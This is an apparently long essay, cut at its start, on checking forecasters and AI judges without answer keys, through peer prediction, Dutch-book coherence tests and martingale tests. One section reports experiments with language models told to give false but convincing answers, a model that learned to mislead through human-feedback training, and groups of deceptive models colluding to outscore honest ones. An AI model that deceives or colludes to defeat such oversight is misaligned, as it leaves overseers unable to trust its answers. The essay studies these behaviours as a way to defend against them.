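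Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts below. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000 people. The "best predictors" are the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
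|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (about 30) | 5% | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Best predictors among them (5) | 0.5% | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Best predictors among them (16) | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and payments for persuasive arguments. They suggest that as the risk of being embarrassed by an outcome receded, people looked for evidence that confirmed their views. One participant also recalled that others' comments often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the details.

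The people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. These lower forecasts may be more accurate, since aiming at a skilled group's forecasts led people towards the truth in the first COVID-19 study.

But Hadshar points out that superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may already know what the others think.

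People may also assume that others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 30%, and expects others to put it at 15% or more, will get a poor reciprocal score when the medians are 0.38% and 3%, even if 30% is the right answer.

### Peer prediction for language models

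*Reciprocal Scoring* had to use prizes to persuade people to aim at the truth, whereas developers can build a peer-prediction score directly into a model's training. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) did this in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, with a method that works on free-form answers and needs no answer key.

Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which I will call the predictor, then estimates how likely one model's answer is, both with and without seeing another model's answer. An answer earns a high score if seeing it helps the predictor. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored, $A_t$ is another model's answer and $j$ is a predictor, the score is

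$$S_s=\sum_t\sum_j\left[\ln \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\right].$$

For example, suppose the predictor gives Bob's answer a probability of 10% at first and 30% given Alice's answer. Alice scores ln 3, or 1.10. If her answer is misleading and instead lowers the probability to 5%, she loses 0.69. For each estimate, the predictor's input includes Alice's and Bob's answers to three earlier questions, so it can learn how their answers relate.

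Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law, and used the correct answers only to check the results. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using quality ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the Llama model.

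Another experiment tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from models instructed to give false but convincing answers. Model judges that rated each answer from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. With a 360-million-parameter predictor and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 78.5% of questions. The same trend appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback rather than through instructions.

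Surprisingly, a stronger predictor can make the method worse. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
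| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, correct answers tended to get lower peer-prediction scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of weak predictors by comparing them to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone learns little from a witness, but one who can't has to rely on the testimony, so an honest witness affects that juror very differently from a dishonest one. This explains why the gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers would shrink as the predictor improves, but not why wrong answers would score higher. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose a predictor, as the researchers recommend.

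Qiu and colleagues' proof that honesty is an equilibrium covers a model that deceives on its own, not a group that colludes. In their retraining experiment, only one of the four models supplying answers was told to deceive. The researchers also tested different numbers of deceptive models. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The researchers describe protection against collusion as an unsolved problem.

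### An error that everyone shares

Deceptive models need not collude to defeat peer scoring, and neither do honest people. It is enough for everyone to make the same mistake. Suppose forecaster $i$'s forecast $f_i$ is the sum of the truth $\theta$, an error $b$ that all the forecasters share, and an individual error $\varepsilon_i$:

$$\text{(1)}\quad f_i=\theta+b+\varepsilon_i$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad f_i-f_j=\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j$$

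Reciprocal scoring depends only on differences between forecasts, so the shared error $b$ cancels out in line 2 and forecasters earn the same however large it is. Recruiting more forecasters averages out their individual errors, which brings the group's median closer to $\theta+b$. The strong agreement between the two COVID-19 teams is therefore evidence that their individual errors were small, but it doesn't show whether they had errors in common, such as errors in the epidemiological models that both teams could read.

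Reciprocal scoring also discourages anyone who notices the shared error from correcting it. In the model that Karger and colleagues use to justify the method, forecasters care both about the truth and about the prize. Let $t$ be a forecaster's own estimate of the truth, $m$ the median they expect from the others, and $\alpha$ and $\pi$ the weights they place on being close to each. Their best report is

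$$\text{(3)}\quad f=\frac{\alpha t+\pi m}{\alpha+\pi}.$$

The researchers assume that everyone's information is unbiased, so $t$ and $m$ are equal and forecasters lose nothing by being honest. But a forecaster in 2020 might have expected 300,000 deaths the next year ($t$) while knowing that the others expected 110,000 ($m$). If the prize mattered nine times as much to this forecaster as the truth, they would report 129,000. A larger prize would encourage more effort, but it would also push the report closer to 110,000.

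Groups of forecasters with different worldviews may each have their own $b$. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The choice of panel therefore largely determines which answer earns money. The target for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 12% if organisers score people against the experts and 2.13% if they use the superforecasters.

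The wording of a question can also create a shared error. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experienced forecasters. But if all the forecasters answer in percentages, peer scores can't reveal any effect.

Language models trained on similar data could share errors in the same way. Suppose most web pages repeat a misconception, and the predictor gives it a 60% chance of being Bob's answer. If Alice repeats the misconception, the probability rises to 90% and she earns 0.41. If she gives the correct answer, it falls to 30% and she loses 0.69. Training on these scores would teach Alice to repeat the misconception. She might avoid the penalty by explaining both the right answer and the common mistake, since that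 would help the predictor predict Bob's answer. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that well-informed models can help predict less informed ones.

Their results by subject are consistent with this worry but don't establish it. Average peer-prediction scores were strongly correlated with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), almost uncorrelated in the humanities (0.02), and negatively correlated in general knowledge (−0.56). Models can make many different mistakes in a calculation, while their mistakes about general knowledge may often come from the same texts. The researchers instead suggest that the pattern arises because models have more similar priors in scientific subjects.

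### Diverse pools and proven records

Recruiting a more diverse group of models doesn't necessarily remove the misconceptions they share. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately the best strategy when models have different priors, provided there are enough models and predictors. They also checked that the method doesn't simply reward similarity, by using models from different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones. But the proof assumes that all the priors come from one population, and a larger sample represents that population better, including whatever its members have in common. The proof also concerns only honesty, and an honest model can repeat a misconception.

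Karger and colleagues suggest that large teams will find information that most people miss. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. If their sources overlap so much that they amount to five independent searchers, that chance rises to 59%. Diversity therefore helps, but people with different views may continue to disagree. The two groups in the tournament didn't converge, and peer scores could show who understood the other side but not which side was right.

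Another reply is to score people only against a panel with a proven record. This is the best defence against careless or eccentric judges, and the superforecasters in the first COVID-19 study had by far the smallest errors. But their records come mostly from questions that resolved within about two years, so a bias about the distant future might never show up in them. The record also doesn't clearly favour one side in the dispute over AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

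Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who designed the method, accept much of this. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they write that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They would trust peer scores only where the scores demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict things people can observe. They propose pairing peer-scored questions with questions that resolve, to measure how quickly the link between peer scores and accuracy weakens as forecasts reach further ahead. Such pairs could expose a shared error on the questions that resolve, but correcting the forecasts for 2100 by the same amount would still require a reason to think they contain the same error.

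## Testing whether a set of probabilities fits together

Unlike peer scoring, which needs several judges, a test of coherence needs only one judge who answers several related questions. The earlier forecasts of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2060 and 10% for one by 2100 can't both be right, and we can tell without waiting for either date. Such mistakes are harder to find in large sets of forecasts, and it is harder still to say how much their absence reveals about calibration.

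### A profit that doesn't depend on the outcome

De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no set of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges don't overlap and together make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833.

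Suppose the model has to trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at prices equal to its probabilities. A bettor buys one ticket on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range:

| Return | Ticket on −1 to 0 | Ticket on 0 to 1 | Ticket sold on −1 to 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Between 0 and 1 | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
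| Anything else | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

The bettor makes 3.34 cents on three $1 tickets, or 0.0111 per unit staked, whatever the stock does.

Half of de Finetti's theorem, that coherent probabilities never allow a Dutch book, is easy to prove. If a single probability distribution produces all the prices, every ticket has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of tickets. A combination that made a profit in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so no such combination exists. The other half, that every incoherent set of probabilities allows a Dutch book, follows from the method for finding the largest sure profit.

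### Finding the largest sure profit

With three related questions the mistake is easy to spot. With dozens, a bettor could combine the tickets in far too many ways to check by hand. Andrews and Sarkar use a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. They first list every outcome that the questions can tell apart. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $b_i$ be the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. The largest sure profit is

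$$\text{(1)}\quad \max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The minimum gives the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum selects the stakes that make it as good as possible. The limit on total stakes keeps the bettor from multiplying the profit by betting more. Formula 1 uses the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events, but not the actual outcomes, so the test works as well for events in 2100 as for events tomorrow.

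Andrews and Sarkar show that the largest sure profit also equals

$$\text{(2)}\quad \min_\pi\;\max_i\;\Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\,\pi_j-p_i\Big|,$$

where $\pi$ can be any probability distribution over the outcomes. Formula 2 asks how far the stated probabilities are from the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In the stock example, raising the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes them add up. If no coherent set matches the stated probabilities exactly, this distance is positive, and so is the sure profit. That proves the other half of the theorem.

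Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that if the program finds no profit, no other test can show that the same answers are incoherent. Asking more questions might still reveal incoherence, because it can raise the largest sure profit but never lower it. A forecast of 10% for a catastrophe by 2100 always passes if it is the only answer tested.

### Fifteen models and one stock market

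Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 language models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 pairs of a stock and a date.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average sure profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.1994, about a hundred times as much. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

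That correlation probably overstates how well coherence predicts accuracy on other questions. Andrews and Sarkar measured both on the same answers, and random errors in those answers make both worse. The actual returns may also have been in the training data of several of the models, which could have improved their Brier scores.

The researchers then tested whether remarks from the user affected GPT-OSS-120B's coherence. Some remarks made its answers about ten times as incoherent. The two with the largest effects were one in which the user expressed optimism about the stock and one in which the user admitted ignorance but added "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Even mentioning a phone battery at 70% or a cup of coffee that morning had a significant effect. So did including the company's name and a relevant headline, which might have been expected to help. Random variation between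 runs explains little of the model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

When the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single prompt, incoherence fell almost to zero. They suggest that models may forecast more coherently when prompted to reason across related events. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) offers a less encouraging explanation, which is that a model that sees all the options together can make its numbers add up by simple arithmetic. A human assessor could do the same with a page of related questions. Asking the questions separately is therefore a better test of whether the judge has a consistent view of the subject.

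Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The average sure profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, nearly four times the next-day figure. The longer horizon may not explain the increase, because these prompts were also more complicated and told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed, and because incoherence didn't rise between two years and ten. These runs show that researchers can measure coherence long before the outcomes arrive, but they provide no evidence that coherence predicts accuracy that far ahead.

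### Coherence and later Brier scores

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether coherence predicts accuracy on questions about world events. The researchers used eight models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. The questions, 242 from forecasting sites and 1,000 based on news articles, all resolved between May and August 2024. The researchers turned them into groups of logically related questions and applied ten checks. They measured each violation by the guaranteed profit it allowed, using a logarithmic pricing rule that penalizes mistakes more heavily near 0% and 100%.

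The table gives the correlation between the size of the violations and the Brier score for some of the checks. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Requirement | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability when reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
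| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than a test of general ability. The conditional check did much better on both sets of questions, possibly because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

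Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation may arise because better models are better at both tasks. They also built a benchmark of 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Developers can use it to compare models now and, once the questions resolve, check whether the more coherent models were also more accurate several years ahead.

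### Repairing an incoherent forecast

The mathematical link between coherence and accuracy is firmer. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better total score in every possible outcome. If a set is already coherent, no other set scores better in every outcome. Both results hold for any strictly proper scoring rule that varies continuously with the forecast, including the Brier and logarithmic scores.

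For the Brier score, the better set is the nearest coherent one. The nearest coherent forecasts to 12% by 2060 and 10% by 2100 are 11% for both. These are the total Brier scores:

| AI catastrophe | Forecasts of 12% and 10% | Forecasts of 11% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2060 | 1.5844 | 1.5842 |
| Between 2060 and 2100 | 0.8244 | 0.8042 |
| Not by 2100 | 0.0244 | 0.0242 |

The proof is geometric. Treat the set of forecasts as a point $f$ whose coordinates are the probabilities, and each possible outcome as a point $v$ whose coordinates are 0 or 1. The total Brier score is then the squared distance from $f$ to $v$. The coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of the outcome points, so they form a region without dents or holes. Let $g$ be the point in this region nearest to $f$. Seen from $g$, the angle between $f$ and any outcome is at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras

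$$\text{(3)}\quad \|f-v\|^2\;\ge\;\|g-v\|^2+\|f-g\|^2.$$

Moving from $f$ to $g$ therefore improves the score by at least $\|f-g\|^2$. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the same guarantee for other proper scores, using a distance measure that matches each score.

This explains part of the correlation among the 15 models. Mistral's average sure profit of 0.1994 means that, on average, at least one of its 14 probabilities had to change by about 0.2 for the set to be coherent. Making its forecasts coherent would therefore have lowered its Brier score by at least 0.0028 (0.2² divided by 14), about a seventh of the difference between the best and worst models.

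But the guaranteed improvement is small when the incoherence is small. The repaired catastrophe forecasts improve by only 0.0002 if there is no catastrophe. If the evidence supports a probability of 1%, or 50%, the repair leaves the main error almost unchanged.

The guarantee also covers only the total score. Raising the forecast for 2100 from 10% to 11% makes that forecast worse if no catastrophe happens. This may help explain a disappointing result from Paleka and colleagues. They built a system that answered a question by generating related questions, collecting a model's forecasts for all of them, and adjusting the forecasts to fit together. It kept only the adjusted forecast for the original question. The system became more consistent on the checks it used for the adjustments, but not reliably on other checks, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

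### Giving coherent people more weight

Coherence can also help an organisation decide whose judgments to trust. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed data from 58 students who judged related statements on 60 topics. For one topic, they gave the probability that the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. The researchers repaired each person's answers and then averaged them, giving less weight to people whose answers had needed larger repairs. At best, this reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with weighting everyone equally.

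In a second dataset, 2,858 people estimated probabilities from statistics about imaginary turtles, and the best reduction was 38.0%. But the statistics determined the correct answers through Bayes' theorem, so the same calculation made people both coherent and accurate. Both percentages are the best results from many combinations of group size and weighting method.

In the general knowledge task, weighting people by their coherence worked better when the related questions were far apart than when they came one after another. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will answer coherently even after dozens of other questions, while someone who is guessing may not remember their earlier guess. Weighting people by their coherence on other topics helped only slightly, so an assessor's coherence about weather or elections may be a poor guide to how well they judge AI models.

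A much larger test also supports weighting. In 2011, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 American presidential election. Weighting people by their credibility, estimated partly from their coherence, produced more accurate forecasts than repairing and combining the estimates without weights.

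Weighting people by their coherence can fail because coherent answers can still be wrong. Four participants in the turtle study answered 50% to every question, which was coherent but inaccurate. They sometimes made the average worse when the researchers heavily favoured the most coherent people in a large group. Someone who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon, and equally certain that Armstrong was not, would also receive full weight.

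Several earlier studies had found no clear link between people's coherence and their accuracy. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) asked 268 poker novices, amateurs and experts how often certain combinations of three cards would appear, along with equivalent questions about coloured balls. To avoid measuring coherence and accuracy on the same answers, they compared each person's coherence on one group of questions with their accuracy on another. Of the 90 correlations, 68 were significantly positive and none were significantly negative.

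Zhu and colleagues reproduce this pattern with a model in which people base their estimates on a limited number of imagined examples. People who imagine more examples make smaller random errors, so their estimates are more coherent and more accurate. In this model, the imagined examples come from the true probabilities, which is reasonable for a deck of cards. But if someone had a mistaken picture of how AI development works and imagined many examples based on it, their estimates would be very coherent but still wrong.

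### Coherent but badly calibrated

A coherence test can detect errors that make a judge's answers conflict, but not a bias that affects all of them consistently. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a dogmatist who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No set of questions lets someone betting against the dogmatist lock in a sure profit. An assessor who gives every AI model a 99% chance of being safe and a 1% chance of being unsafe also passes the test, even if a third of the models are dangerous.

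Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) show in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that overconfidence can make a model look more coherent. They asked a Qwen reasoning model two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They also named the director and asked the second step alone. The model's confidence in its answer to the full question should not exceed its confidence in the second step, because the full question also requires identifying the director.

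When Matta and colleagues measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model broke this rule on 31% of questions. When they asked the model to state its confidence, it broke the rule on only 4.9%, mainly because it nearly always answered close to 100%. On a separate set of factual questions, the stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.778, compared with 0.251 for the sampled answers. Someone who chose the measure that broke the rule less often would therefore have chosen the one with far worse calibration.

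Changes to a model can also affect coherence and calibration differently. A version of Llama 70B with extra training on human feedback had a slightly lower calibration error than the original (0.325 versus 0.365), but its violations of the conditional rule were 15% larger. Asking a smaller Llama model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and those violations by 41%, but barely changed how much its confidence depended on the wording of a question. Matta and colleagues' results support the conclusion that improving either calibration or coherence doesn't reliably improve the other, which is weaker than their suggestion that the two are independent.

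The correlations with accuracy also come from models that, as far as anyone has reported, were not trained on these tests. Andrews proposes using the sure profit as a training penalty, but only alongside other objectives. A model trained on this penalty alone could reduce it to zero by giving each of the four ranges a 25% probability for every stock and adding these up correctly for the other events. Its coherence would then not be evidence that it knew anything about stocks. Paleka and colleagues raise the same concern about their own checks.

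There is better evidence that training for accuracy improves coherence than that the reverse is true. Andrews cites a case in which training on resolved questions improved coherence without targeting it. Developers who train directly for coherence should therefore keep some kinds of coherence checks out of training and also measure accuracy on questions that resolve. Otherwise they could mistake a model that has learned to give consistent answers for one that has become more accurate.

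## Testing whether beliefs move as they should

The coherence tests above compare probabilities that a judge gives at one moment. Overseers also update their probabilities as evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for such updates, limits how those probabilities can change over time.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI model is safe, and will see the result of an audit tomorrow. The assessor believes that safe models pass the audit 90% of the time and unsafe ones 40%, so they put the chance of a pass at 70% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4). By Bayes' rule, a pass would raise their confidence that the model is safe to 77% (0.54 / 0.70), and a failure would lower it to 20% (0.06 / 0.30). The average of these two figures, weighted by the chance of each result, is 60%, the assessor's original confidence.

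The same thing happens with any claim $A$ and any evidence. If $e$ stands for each possible result, the expected future probability is

$$\text{(1)}\quad \sum_e \Pr(e)\,\Pr(A\mid e)=\sum_e \Pr(A \text{ and } e)=\Pr(A).$$

Under the martingale property, a person's current estimate should equal the average estimate they expect to hold later. If a researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% but expects next year's models to raise that estimate to 20% on average, the researcher already has a reason to say 20%.

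The property allows a rise to be more likely than a fall. The assessor will probably become more confident tomorrow, but a pass would add only 17 points and a failure would take away 40.

We can test the martingale property using only the sequence of forecasts, without knowing the outcome or what evidence the forecaster saw. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, use a strict definition of calibration, under which each forecast must also make use of the forecaster's earlier ones. They prove that a sequence that breaks the martingale property can't be calibrated in this sense for any outcome. Passing the test is much less informative. If someone relabelled a good series of rain forecasts as election forecasts, it would still pass.

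### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turn the martingale property into a test that is easy to calculate. They measure movement as the sum of squared revisions, and uncertainty at probability $p$ as $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

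To prove this for a single revision from $p$ to $q$, subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement:

$$\text{(2)}\quad (q-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-q(1-q)\big]=(2p-1)(p-q)$$

Given $p$, the martingale property makes the expected value of $p-q$ zero, so the expression averages zero. Summing over revisions extends this result to a sequence of any length, whether or not the question ever resolves. The right-hand side is positive when a probability moves back towards 50% and negative when it moves further away, so the test detects a tendency to move in either direction.

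Suppose an assessor's confidence goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, and up to 80% again. Each revision is 0.3, which is 0.09 when squared, so the total movement is 0.27. Uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09. The assessor's confidence has moved three times as much as that reduction would suggest.

This path alone doesn't show a mistake, because evidence sometimes conflicts. Suppose an assessor starts at 50% and runs three independent checks, each of which gives the right answer 80% of the time. These are the possible results if the assessor applies Bayes' rule perfectly:

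| Results of the checks | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.112 | 0.235 | −0.123 |
| Only the third disagrees | 16% | 0.130 | 0.090 | +0.040 |
| The first two disagree | 32% | 0.270 | 0.090 | +0.180 |
| Average | | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0 |

A perfect assessor will therefore move by 0.27 about a third of the time. But across many models, the cases with too much movement should balance the cases with too little. If they don't, the assessor is misusing the evidence.

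A single path can still be strong evidence that someone isn't following Bayes' rule if their beliefs move enough. In their 2019 working version, Augenblick and Rabin show that someone who starts at 50% and follows Bayes' rule has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. It would take 23 swings between 50% and 80% to reach that figure. A single path with very little movement never proves anything, because a long run of uneventful days can justify a slow drift in one direction.

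### Forecasters, markets and a baseball algorithm

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts. A ratio of 1 means that movement matched the fall in uncertainty.

| Forecasts | Events | Number of forecasts | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on world politics, 2011–2014 | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| Baseball algorithm (Fangraphs) | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
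| Sports betting market (Betfair) | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

The 3,408 volunteers moved their forecasts 20% too much. Some people seem to do this habitually, because those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. The correlation between the two halves was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. An organisation could use this measure to find assessors who regularly overreact.

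The ratio of 1.20 includes the final jump to 0% or 100% when a question resolved. Without those jumps, the ratio was 1.32, so the test would have revealed the problem even if no question had ever resolved.

The betting market came close to equality, and closer still (1.01) when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. The baseball algorithm's estimates moved slightly too little, even though they were well calibrated in the ordinary sense. The algorithm estimates a team's chances from past games in similar situations, and it fell short possibly because it doesn't account for how the current game reached its present state. Someone who based each estimate only on the latest piece of evidence could also be calibrated at every moment, while swinging back and forth without ever becoming more certain.

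Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined successive forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, the revisions were positively correlated, so one upward revision tended to follow another.

A forecaster who dislikes changing their mind in public would produce this pattern. Wilkinson and Ferro model one who always reports the average of their previous forecast and the best current one. If evidence raises the right probability from 50% to 80% and no more evidence arrives, this forecaster will report 65%, then 72.5%, then about 76%. The total movement approaches 0.03, although uncertainty falls by 0.09. A reader who knew the habit could double the first revision and get to 80% immediately.

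Forecasts of quantities allow a finer test than checking whether the central estimate drifts, because a forecaster can be right about the middle of the range and wrong about its width. Wilkinson and Ferro draw a random value from the newer forecast and note its percentile in the older one. Over many pairs of forecasts, these percentiles should be evenly spread. If they cluster in the middle, the older ranges were too wide for the news that later arrived.

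### The Martingale Score

Language models that reason in steps also revise their beliefs, even when no new information comes in from outside. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's initial belief predicts how its belief will change as it reasons. They fitted a straight line across many questions:

$$\text{(3)}\quad b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{before}}+\varepsilon$$

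The Martingale Score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise more, or fall less, than beliefs that start low. He et al. call this entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, the average change in belief is 8 percentage points higher for claims that start at 90% than for claims that start at 10%.

The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which newer systems have since overtaken. The models answered forecasting questions, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper after reading its reviews on OpenReview. Each model either reasoned alone, step by step, or debated a copy of itself. It did so under three kinds of prompt: no special instructions, instructions to question its own view,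 and instructions to argue only for its existing view. This made 18 combinations of model and prompt in each domain.

| Domain | Average score, reasoning alone | Positive scores, reasoning alone | Positive scores, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| OpenReview | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer. He et al. report a higher average for OpenReview, 0.086, apparently because they ignored the minus signs. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 of those were statistically significant. Asking the models to question their own views lowered the average only from 0.072 to 0.067. Debate removed the pattern in forecasting but not in the other two domains, where people can't easily check the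 answers. Strangely, all three negative scores came from models told to argue only for their existing view.

In forecasting, where the researchers had the outcomes, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. A setup with a score near zero did slightly better than answering 50% every time, and one with a score of 0.04 did slightly worse. He et al. acknowledge that they did not show this link for OpenReview, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to judge accuracy against. The score was therefore linked to accuracy in one of the two domains where they could check, which is modest support for using it on questions of opinion, which have no answer key.

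A second model, usually GPT-4o, measured belief by reading the reasoning up to each step and giving its own probability as an independent observer. The score may therefore partly measure how easily one-sided arguments persuade the observer. Other judges, including two people, mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88), but the same arguments could have swayed them all.

A positive score can also come from sound reasoning that corrects underconfident first answers. Suppose a model starts at 60% on a hundred claims and moves to 70% after reasoning. The reasoning made it overconfident if 60 of the claims are true, but corrected its initial underconfidence if 70 are. The model violates the martingale property in both cases, and we need the outcomes to know which of its answers to trust. The forecasting results suggest overconfidence, at least for the models tested.

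### Judgments that never resolve

An organisation that audits AI models could apply the test to its own assessors. Suppose the assessor from the first example gives each of 100 models a 60% chance of being safe before its audit. If the assessor's assumptions are right, about 70 models will pass and average confidence will stay at 60%. If 90 pass instead, average confidence will rise to 71%, an increase too large to be luck.

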